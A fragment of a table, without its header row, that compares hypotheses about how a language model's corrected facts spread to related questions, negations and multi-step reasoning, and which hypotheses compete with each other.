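| Independent facts carry no information about one another | No obstacle | No obstacle | Improve only through stored knowledge or answer patterns | Compatible with all |
| The correction leaves other answers open | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee of improvement or of staying the same | Compatible with all, but predicts little alone |
| The model learns co-occurrence without the association | Direct questions succeed, negations fail | Mostly fail | No help | Competes with separate storage and retrieval over why a memorised fact is hard to use |
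| A change spreads as far as facts share gradients | Succeed if the gradients are similar, often not in another language | Succeed only if the same change favours the right new answer | Little effect from one correction, possibly more from thousands | Compatible with most, but competes with similarity of internal vectors as a predictor of side effects |
| Storage and retrieval use different states or weights | Fail if the question leads to a different internal state | Fail if the fact doesn't reach the layers that combine facts | Improve if the model has stored them and training opens a shared route | Competes with co-occurrence over memorised facts, compatible with the rest |
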